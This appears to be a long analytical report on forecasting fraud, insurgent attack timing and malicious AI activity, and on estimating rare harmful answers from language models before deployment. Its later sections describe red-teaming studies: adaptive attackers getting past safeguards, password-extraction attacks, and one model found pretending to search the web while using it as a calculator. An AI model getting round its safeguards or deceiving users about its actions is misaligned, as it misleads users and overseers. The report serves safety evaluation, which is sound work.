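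The estimate from a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also depended heavily on two answers. The FTC discarded them from a sample of nearly 5,000, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion. The agency's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either identity theft fell sharply in 2006 and then rebounded, or the surveys were very noisy.

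A larger survey sample does not correct false answers. People cannot report a loss below zero, but they can exaggerate without limit, so errors tend to push the total up. Invented losses distort estimates most for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported cases are false.

UK Finance's bank records avoid much of this problem because they count confirmed cases instead of scaling up a sample, although they miss victims who never tell their bank. The FBI does not scale up its totals either, but it relies on victims to come forward. The Consumer Federation of America adjusts for unreported crime. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation's estimate for 2025 is more than seven times the FBI's total. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about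 seven times the FBI's. If the federation used the same multiplier for both, its AI figure adds no information about AI beyond what the FBI reported.

### Deepfakes

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee had at first been suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but after the call made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

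UK Finance recorded 197 cases of CEO fraud in 2025, with an average loss of just over £28,000. Total losses from CEO fraud fell 53% to £5.6 million, even though deepfake tools were improving. A single UK case as large as the Arup loss, roughly £20 million, would have more than quadrupled that total but added less than 2% to all payment fraud losses.

UK losses from criminals posing as the police or a bank also fell in 2025, by 18%. So cloned voices have not yet caused a visible rise in the types of fraud where they seem most useful. They may still have made some scams more successful, but better warnings could have more than offset the added losses.

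UK Finance has no category for AI. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as AI-related (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the label only when the victim mentioned AI. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses and business email compromise only $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime.

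The true figure is probably higher, because victims fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake. The label can also include cases where the criminals never used AI, since someone who lost money on a worthless "AI trading" scheme might still mention it. The higher average loss does not show that AI makes fraud more costly, since most of the money was lost to investment fraud, where losses are large anyway.

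These figures are still a better basis for estimates than the deepfake counts that security companies publish. A company usually counts the attempts it detects among its own customers, so its count can rise because it gained customers or improved its detector. It also benefits if fraud looks alarming. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two such companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, cite a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025, a year in which confirmed APP cases rose 7%. Both numbers may be right, but insurers pay for losses rather than attempts. UK Finance also has an interest, since it wants technology companies to share the cost of fraud, but its members report confirmed losses under agreed definitions.

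### Does the total hold when the methods change?

UK Finance's figures for 2020 to 2025 divide payment fraud into 17 types. A forecast that each year's losses would equal the previous year's would have been wrong by an average of 6% for the total and 23% for individual types. The error would have been much larger for some types in some years. For example, CEO fraud rose 165% in 2021 and fell by half in 2025.

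The total seems to be predictable mainly because unrelated rises and falls in the 17 types of fraud cancel out. If the types had risen and fallen independently, the total would typically have changed by about £82 million a year, and the actual figure was £78 million. If criminals had largely switched from one type to another, lower losses in one would have been offset by higher losses in another, and the total would have changed much less. Five yearly changes are too few to rule out a moderate amount of switching.

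The UK total is also less steady over longer periods. Card fraud fell 44% from 2008 to 2011. In the United States, losses reported to the FBI tripled from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025, so forecasts that repeated the previous year's figure would have been 18% to 33% too low. Extending the previous year's growth rate would have worked better, with errors of 23%, 9% and 6% for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The evidence therefore supports short-term forecasts of total fraud that allow for a trend, but it gives much less support to forecasts by method.

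Forecasts can also fail when the number of cases and the average loss change in opposite directions. UK card fraud cases roughly doubled from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £339 to £158. A forecast using the correct number of cases for 2025 but the average loss from 2016 would have been £1.28 billion, more than twice the actual £595 million. UK Finance says one-time passcodes reduced the loss per case, although criminals often get around them by tricking customers into revealing the code.

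Payment fraud is a poor test of whether a heavy-tailed curve fits, despite its millions of events, because UK Finance publishes totals for each type instead of individual losses. Outsiders therefore cannot fit the tail and have to take α from other data, such as the 2.24 that Dacorogna and colleagues found for large losses reported to the French Gendarmerie. If all UK CEO fraud losses followed a power law with that α and the average loss for 2025, the chance of at least one Arup-sized loss in a year would be about 0.8%. With the 2024 figures, it would be about 1.8%. The 2025 estimate is lower because there were fewer cases and the average loss was smaller, so the drop is weak evidence about whether deepfakes have made a £20 million theft easier.

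## Attack timing: from insurgents in Afghanistan to a 2024 forecast about AI

Forecasts of fraud go wrong when criminals adapt, because forecasters assume that next year will resemble this one. In the physicist Neil Johnson's model, attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and how quickly attackers gain an advantage determines when the next attack comes. He applied the model to insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and later to malicious uses of AI.

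### The progress curve

Factories and surgical teams work faster with practice, and engineers describe the improvement with a progress curve. For attacks, the curve is

τ_n = τ_1·n^(−b)

Here τ_1 is the number of days between the first two attacks, τ_n is the nth gap, and b sets how fast the gaps shrink. The exponent b is unrelated to the tail exponent α. If τ_1 is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the 25th is 20 and the hundredth is 10. If b is zero the gaps stay the same, and if b is negative they lengthen.

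*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) fitted this curve to "fatal days", days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. The data came from iCasualties, a public website, and ran to the summer of 2010. The paper left out attacks that killed no soldiers because they happened almost every day, so every gap was about one day and there was no curve to fit.

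### A race between attacker and defender

The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for arms races between species. In Johnson's version, the insurgents are the Red Queen, and R is their lead over the military. The lead changes by a step after each fatal day, depending on which side adapts better.

Suppose each step independently adds d to the lead or subtracts d from it, with equal probability. The average lead is then zero. But the variances of independent steps add, so after n steps the variance is n·d² and the typical size of the lead is d·√n. Johnson and colleagues assume that the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead. The gap between fatal days is one divided by the rate, so it shrinks as n^(−0.5), which is the progress curve with b = 0.5.

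Other values of b arise when the steps are not independent. If the military never responds, every step favors the insurgents, so the lead is n·d and b is 1. If the military cancels each gain soon after it appears, the lead stays near zero and b is close to 0. If success leads to further success, b can exceed 1.

The derivation has weak points. The square-root rule describes the typical lead across many races, but the lead in a single race can return to zero at any time, so the theory does not imply a smooth curve in any one province. The model also measures time only in fatal days, so it cannot represent a military that improves during a long lull. And because the theory can explain any value of b from zero upwards, a good fit is only weak evidence that a race produced the curve.

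### Forecasts from a single gap

Across Afghan provinces, the fitted values of b and τ_1 lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.9:

b = 0.91·log10(τ_1) − 1.25

Provinces whose first two fatal days were further apart therefore escalated faster. A first gap of 24 days gives b = 0. A first gap of 100 days gives b = 0.57, so the tenth gap should be 27 days and the fiftieth 11 days.

To forecast attacks in a newly violent province, an analyst takes the first gap, reads b off the line, and adds up the predicted gaps to get the date of every later fatal day. Johnson and colleagues tested this by leaving out one province at a time, fitting the line to the others, and forecasting the omitted province from its first gap alone. They show the results for deaths from improvised explosive devices (IEDs) in Kandahar and Kabul, and for all hostile deaths in Farah. Predicted and actual dates agreed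 well over several years, and they report that even their worst forecast for any province had the right order of magnitude. The actual fatal days tended to fall later and later than predicted, which they attribute to the military getting better at disrupting attacks.

They also argue that the straight line shows a loose connection between provinces, perhaps because insurgents copied successful tactics from one another, and that unconnected provinces would be scattered at random. But unconnected provinces would also line up if they had similar gaps between fatal days early in their records. Each province's fitted line pivots around the middle of its own data, so a line that starts higher must also fall more steeply. Substituting the formula for b into the progress curve shows that every province on the straight line has the same gap, about 24 days, around its 13th fatal day. The forecasts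 may still work, but they would then rest on similar levels of violence and not on a law of escalation.

Only about half of the provinces, including 9 of 18 in Iraq, had enough fatal days to fit a line. Johnson and colleagues say that coin tosses would produce the same result, since the military would be ahead most of the time in about half of all races. But a forecaster who uses the line for a province with just two fatal days is assuming that violence will continue there, because the line comes only from provinces where it did.

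### The surge in Iraq

In Iraqi provinces the gaps shortened at first, as in Afghanistan, but began to lengthen around the time of the 2007 US troop surge. When Johnson and colleagues restarted the count at the turning point, the fitted b was generally negative. A curve fitted before the surge would have predicted ever more frequent deaths when they were becoming rarer.

The extra troops gave the insurgents more targets, so the lengthening gaps are evidence against the idea that fatal days simply increase with the number of soldiers. But many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq at about the same time as the surge, and we can't separate the effects of the two changes from the timing alone.

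Johnson and colleagues treat a sudden departure from the curve as a warning that the conflict has changed, and they found that restarting the count made the curve accurate again. The curve is therefore reasonable for monitoring but poor for forecasting past the next change in tactics. They located the Iraqi turning points in hindsight, from the lowest value of a running average. An analyst at the time could have recognised that low only after gaps had been lengthening for a while. They also ended the Afghan data in summer 2010, when General Petraeus took command and, by their account, a surge began there. So the good forecasts all come from periods without a major change in the defence.

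The same curve has also been useful for studying attacks by a government. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fitted it to US drone strikes and found that escalation slowed after a main drone base closed in 2011.

### Criticism

In July 2011, *Science* published a version of the work that added suicide bombings and 3,143 attacks by terrorist groups. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the team found that the rate of fatal attacks in Kabul and Zabul had stayed steady and took this as a sign that the military was containing the violence there.

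*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, soon criticised the data. It counted 440 fatal IED attacks in the Afghan data, against at least 21,000 IEDs that had exploded or been discovered, a share of about 2%. In Iraq the share was about 1.4%. The data left out attacks on civilians and on local security forces. The gap between fatal days depends on how often a bomb kills a soldier as well as on how many bombs there are. If the share of bombs that kill rises from 2% to 4%, fatal days become roughly twice as frequent with no change in the insurgents' activity. Better-armoured vehicles would make fatal days less frequent.

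The Monkey Cage also objected that the model includes the insurgents and the military but leaves out the civilians whose support both sides were competing for, and that the team had barely tested rival explanations. The team had compared the fatal days with a timeline of battles, elections and troop increases, compiled partly from Wikipedia, and found that these events did not follow a similar curve. That is a weak test, because a troop increase could affect the timing of attacks even if troop increases did not follow a progress curve themselves.

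Another blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, complained that the *Science* paper mostly fitted curves and gave only one example of a prediction. The earlier version's forecasts for three provinces partly answer this complaint. Johnson (2011) replied in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that every published critique was fundamentally flawed, though he also described conflict as a three-way struggle in which civilians are not passive.

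The most substantial rival explanation is recruitment. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008 and found that the gaps between a group's attacks shrank with an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.1. In their model, small cells plan attacks in parallel, and each attack brings in recruits who form new cells. After k attacks the group's size is roughly proportional to k, so the gap is proportional to 1/k even if no cell gets faster. Clauset and Gleditsch object that Johnson's race is hard to check because nobody has specified how real events change each side's position in it, whereas researchers can estimate group size. Among the 80 groups with both a size estimate and at least two deadly attacks, larger groups attacked more often.

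The two explanations imply different defences. The military should adapt faster if insurgents win by adapting, but reduce their numbers if they win by recruiting, because new tactics will not stop attacks from accelerating while the group is still growing.

Some evidence suggests that attacks do not steadily accelerate. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* found that gaps between attacks in the same city followed an exponential distribution, as they would if attacks arrived at random, and concluded that knowing past attacks does not help predict the next. The paper acknowledges that looking at whole cities may average out local patterns. A distribution of gaps also ignores their order, so it could hide a moderate trend. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* studied the attacks leading up to unusually deadly ones and found that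 gaps shortened over the first half of the sequence and lengthened over the second.

The curve also doesn't measure severity. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) notes that neither Johnson's model nor Clauset's links the timing of attacks to how well attackers perform. Clauset and Gleditsch found that the deadliness of an attack did not depend on a group's size or experience. If so, acceleration raises tail risk only by increasing the number of attacks.

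Their recruitment model depends on the assumption that attacks need human labour. They wrote in 2012 that even cyberterrorism would probably not scale up without advances in general artificial intelligence. Where AI systems can do the attackers' work, group size no longer limits the pace of attacks, and a curve fitted to groups of people may not apply.

### A forecast for AI

In January 2024, *PNAS Nexus* published a forecast that malicious AI activity would occur almost daily by the middle of that year, ahead of the US election. In *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024) focused mainly on hate speech and disinformation on social media. They considered malicious AI activity too new for reliable event data, so they based their curve on earlier attacks involving other technologies. According to GW Today's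 *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024), an article from Johnson's university, these were attacks by trading algorithms on US financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013.

From these they took "log β ≈ 2", where β is the exponent called b above, and "log τ_1 ≈ 2", which means a first gap of about 100 days. They noted that this matched the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the next wave of AI models in 2023, but that is a gap between product releases rather than attacks. They also expected malicious users to prefer GPT-2, an older model that can run on a laptop and lacks the filters of newer ones. GPT-2 had been public since 2019, so by their own reasoning they could have started counting three years before ChatGPT.

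The paper doesn't state a starting date, but its comparison with ChatGPT makes ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 the natural choice. The rest of the calculation needs only the progress curve, on which the gap falls to one day at n = τ_1^(1/b). The waiting time is the sum of all the gaps up to that point. With a first gap of 100 days and an exponent of 1, the 100 gaps add up to 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 519 days.

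| Exponent b | Number of gaps until attacks are daily | Days after launch | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin tosses) | 10,000 | 19,854 | 2077 |
| 0.57 (Afghan line) | about 3,200 | about 7,300 | late 2042 |
| 0.9 | 167 | 726 | November 2024 |
| 1 | 100 | 519 | May 2024 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 401 | January 2024 |
| 2 | 10 | 155 | May 2023 |
| 100 (as printed) | 2 | about 100 | March 2023 |

The published date does not follow from the printed exponent. Since log τ_1 ≈ 2 stands for 100 days, log β ≈ 2 should mean an exponent of 100, and the second gap between attacks would then last far less than a second. If the "log" before β is a mistake and the exponent is 2, attacks would have become daily in May 2023, before the first version of the paper appeared. That version, *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2023), used the same two inputs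 but forecast "early 2024" instead of mid-2024.

An exponent of about 1 reproduces the published date for daily attacks. In the race model, that is the value for a defender who never responds. If coin tosses decide the race instead, daily attacks take about 54 years to arrive. The date is sensitive to small errors in the exponent, since 0.9 puts daily attacks three weeks after the US election. It depends as much on the first gap between attacks. With the exponent at 1, a first gap of 50 days gives July 2023 and one of 200 days gives February 2026.

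Johnson, Sear and Illari call their estimates crude and their predictions speculative, and they propose updating the curve as real events occur. They could have started before publication, since with an exponent of 1 the curve implies 22 attacks between ChatGPT's launch and December 6, 2023, when the journal accepted the paper. Trying to list those attacks would have either tested the forecast or shown that it was unclear which events counted.

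### What counts as an attack?

The paper defines a "bad-actor" community as one in which at least two of the 20 latest posts contain hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. It does not define an AI attack. An attack could be one AI-written post, one fake account, or a months-long campaign, and each choice gives a different date.

In July 2024, right after the forecast date, US authorities exposed a Russian operation that used an AI tool called Meliorator to run nearly 1,000 fake accounts on X, according to *AI-driven disinformation*. The accounts had AI-generated portraits, plausible names and invented life stories. The operation could count as one attack, as nearly 1,000 if each account is an attack, or as nearly 1,000 a day if each post is an attack and every account posted once a day. It is also unclear whether to date the attack from the first post or from its exposure.

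If any malicious AI-written post counts as an attack, attacks were almost certainly daily by mid-2024, as forecast, but they had probably become daily long before then, so the forecast got the timing wrong. If only exposed campaigns by governments or organised groups count, nothing made public by mid-2024 suggests one a day. Fraud complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related averaged about 61 a day in 2025. Public databases of AI incidents mostly log cases that journalists have reported, so the rate of new entries partly reflects press attention.

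The Afghan study produced a curve only because it counted fatal days and left out the attacks that happened every day. A forecast of daily AI attacks also has to define an attack first, using a threshold such as a minimum loss or number of victims, and needs one body to apply that threshold throughout. Without a threshold, the forecast also has little bearing on rare, very large harms, because a thousand ignored posts add almost nothing to the risk of one.

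A separate part of the paper does deal with size. It models how malicious communities link up into clusters, and how a defender such as a platform's moderators breaks the clusters apart. Cluster sizes follow a power law with

α = 2 + r²/(2r + 1)

where r is the defender's total strength divided by the attackers'. When the two are equal, α is 2.33. When the defender is twice as strong, α is 2.8, and the chance that a cluster is at least 1,000 times the minimum size falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 250,000. As in the model of terrorist planning and police detection, the tail depends on the balance between the two sides. The formula agrees with the authors' simulations, but they had no data on AI-equipped clusters to test it against. It also measures a cluster by the number of communities in it, and a large cluster need not do much harm.

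## Forecasting rare harmful answers from AI models

Johnson and colleagues had no reliable record of AI attacks, so they took their curve from older attacks. A company that wants to know how often its model will give harmful answers can create its own data by putting thousands of questions to the model before release. But a test may contain a thousand queries, while users send popular models billions a day, so an answer too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use.

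### From a small test to a large deployment

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, call the chance that a query gets the harmful answer its elicitation probability, p. If the model refuses every time in a test, every query's count of harmful answers is zero, but p still differs from query to query, and the queries with the highest p account for most of the risk.

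The method converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A p of 1 in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5 and 50% gives 0.4. The score has no upper or lower limit, and every score converts back into a valid probability, whereas a line drawn through the probabilities themselves could run past 100%.

The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest stands for about 1 query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about 1 in 100.
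2. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
3. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

As a result, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose that in two tests of 1,000 queries the highest p is 1 in 10,000. The tenth highest is 1 in 1,000,000 in test A and 1 in 215,000 in test B. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

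| Queries in deployment | Highest p, test A | Highest p, test B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 19% |

On line A, about one query in 2.4 billion produces the harmful answer at least half the time, compared with one in a trillion on line B. The two lines give similar forecasts for 10,000 queries, but the number of queries needed to find one that dangerous differs 400-fold.

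### Why the highest scores might lie on a line

Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest value in a sample. Just as averages of many independent draws usually tend towards a bell curve, the largest of n draws, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three shapes as n grows. One comes from power-law tails, another from many quantities with a hard upper limit, and the third, the Gumbel distribution, from tails in between, such as those of the bell curve and the log-normal. Far out in a Gumbel tail, each equal step up in score cuts the share of queries above that score by the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

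The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes these scores follow. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as developers use more computing power. They argue that keeping the best of n queries resembles training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel, but it doesn't prove that the Gumbel fits. The theorem also describes very large samples, so the ten highest scores out of 1,000 may not be far enough into the tail for it to apply.

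### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers split these queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the highest p in the deployment. They tested two Claude models and the base version of each.

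With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were that close and the average error was about a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The average error fell from about a factor of 100 with 100 test queries to about a factor of 20 with 1,000.

A log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a company to think a model is safe to release when it isn't.

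The fitted line tends to be too high partly because the analyst assumes that the highest-scoring of 1,000 queries is a 1-in-1,000 query. On average (on a logarithmic scale), that query is as rare as 1 in about 1,800. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this assumption makes the line too steep.

Many queries with a low p can also add up to a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too. Using 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal.

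Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed sentence, because it can be calculated without sampling any answers. Paraphrases did not count. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

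### The same question, ten thousand times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed sentence with an AI judge that rates whole answers. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any wording designed to get around safety training. They first had each model pick its most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 random answers per request.

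| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. The figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flags at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers, but it may err more often on other models' answers.

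Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a harmful-answer probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

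The team then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. Rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 670. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but jumps this large mean that testing one wording is a poor way to predict the result for another.

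Estimates over many wordings were more useful. The researchers used a test set of 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest p in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was easier than the task in the 2025 paper, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the test set, and nearly every request in it also appeared in the test set with different wording.

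### When the test misses a kind of query

According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the straight-line forecast works only if the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and the test includes the kinds of query that will score highest. If a dangerous kind makes up 1 query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the milder kinds.

The forecast was tested on real messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, whereas in the 2025 experiments it had usually been too high. One likely reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all the 2025 queries for each question from one set of instructions, while real users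 write many different kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to be easier to forecast, rather than improving the forecasting method. During training they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, measured the error in forecasting the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce it. In their main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. About 0.3% of the queries were much stronger attacks, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

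Training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold for passwords not used in training. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training to perform better.

A model can also become predictable by consistently behaving badly. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses a training signal only when it would lower a score. With that rule, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

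These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from artificial tasks. On the toxic WildChat messages, a gentler form of the training reduced the squared error by only a factor of about three.

### A check against real users

Simulated deployments cannot reveal whether users change their behaviour when a new model arrives. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from an unreleased model, and had an AI grader count instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Some were disallowed content, and others, such as deceiving the user, were misconduct by the model rather than misuse. After release, they counted again in real conversations.

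OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall, but the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

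Most of the large errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's software exactly. Changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This is good evidence that what ordinary users ask changes little from one release to the next, but it doesn't show the same for determined attackers.

The approach counts bad answers directly, without extrapolating, so it can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

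### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their method. They study "non-adaptive adversaries" and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but note that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that attackers who adapt keep getting past safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives their success rate as about half within ten tries, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably getting past safeguards differs more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

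An attacker who adapts can get the results of a much larger n than the number of queries they send. Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 is of a kind that produces all the highest values of p. Someone who sends 10,000 random queries will include about ten of that kind. An attacker who recognises the first one after 1,000 tries and then sends only that kind will include 9,000, about as many as 9 million random queries would contain. On line A in the earlier table, this raises the highest p from 0.2% to about 16%. The forecast is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for a determined attacker, but it may be far too high for ordinary traffic, since few users behave like the simulated attackers.

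The probability of a rare answer always depends on the pool of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used several artificial pools to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They found that the estimates varied substantially with both the pool and the model, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

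In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest of four attack families and deployment contained the other three. Training on the same mismatch fixed the forecast, but it required examples of the stronger attacks, which are unavailable for attacks that have not been invented yet.

After a structural break, such as a new model or a newly discovered attack, analysts of AI models can run new queries and refit the line right away, whereas analysts of terrorism must wait for incidents. Jones and colleagues suggest doing this continuously during deployment, using the highest p seen so far as a warning signal.

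### From a harmful answer to harm

A harmful answer causes no damage until somebody uses it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces each risk from a hazard to an event to its consequences, and a forecast of harmful answers covers only the start of that path. For damage to follow, the user must intend harm, and the answer must be correct and add something to what a search engine or textbook would have provided. The user must then act on the answer, succeed, and avoid being stopped.

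Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a year. One in 100 goes to someone who intends harm, one in 10 of those adds anything useful, and one in 100 of the useful ones leads to a successful attack. That makes 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If the forecast of answers is ten times too low, the true figure is one attack a decade. If that forecast is right but each of the three fractions is ten times too low, the true figure is ten attacks a year.

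*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as the yearly risk with the AI assistant available minus the yearly risk without it. Its example assumes that novices can cause large-scale harm only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Getting round the safeguards also takes time, and if it takes more time than the assistant saves, the answer is of little use to the attacker.

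The elicitation probability measures how likely an answer is, not how severe the resulting harm is, so no one can derive the tail exponent α of that harm from it. Some harm comes from answers that a judge would not flag, as when a fraudster asks for a polite business email.

Measuring uplift directly means comparing people who have the AI system with people who don't, which can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using studies of older models to learn how uplift rises with scores on public benchmarks, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. It would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit. This method has the same weakness as the other extrapolations, because attackers may use a new model in ways that people in the older studies never tried.

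## The record of AI misuse incidents from 2023 to 2026

Several organisations keep records of real AI misuse cases. Only such records show what attackers do with a model, since tests measure what it will say. The two that publish yearly figures both report steep rises, but each organisation counts something different, and few measure how much harm a case did.

### Who counts what

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a case, and most entries rest on news articles. The entries include robotaxi crashes and invented legal citations as well as scams, so the totals are not counts of misuse alone. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, 64 are grouped under scams, political influence or sexual imagery, where most of the harm is deliberate.

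The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger and more automated count, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor held about 18,100 entries in early October 2026, up from about 14,650 in early May, or roughly 23 more a day. The entries include a speech in which the head of the investment company SoftBank warned about AI, listed as a hazard, and a North Korean missile test, listed as an incident.

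A narrower list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), covers only cyberattacks in which, according to a published report, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It grades each case by the strength of the evidence for AI use, and rates 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed.

| Year | AI Incident Database (all AI harms) | *AI Hacking Incidents* (cyberattacks) | Cyberattacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
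|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 233 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 362 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 | no yearly total yet | 177 (to November 17) | 79 |

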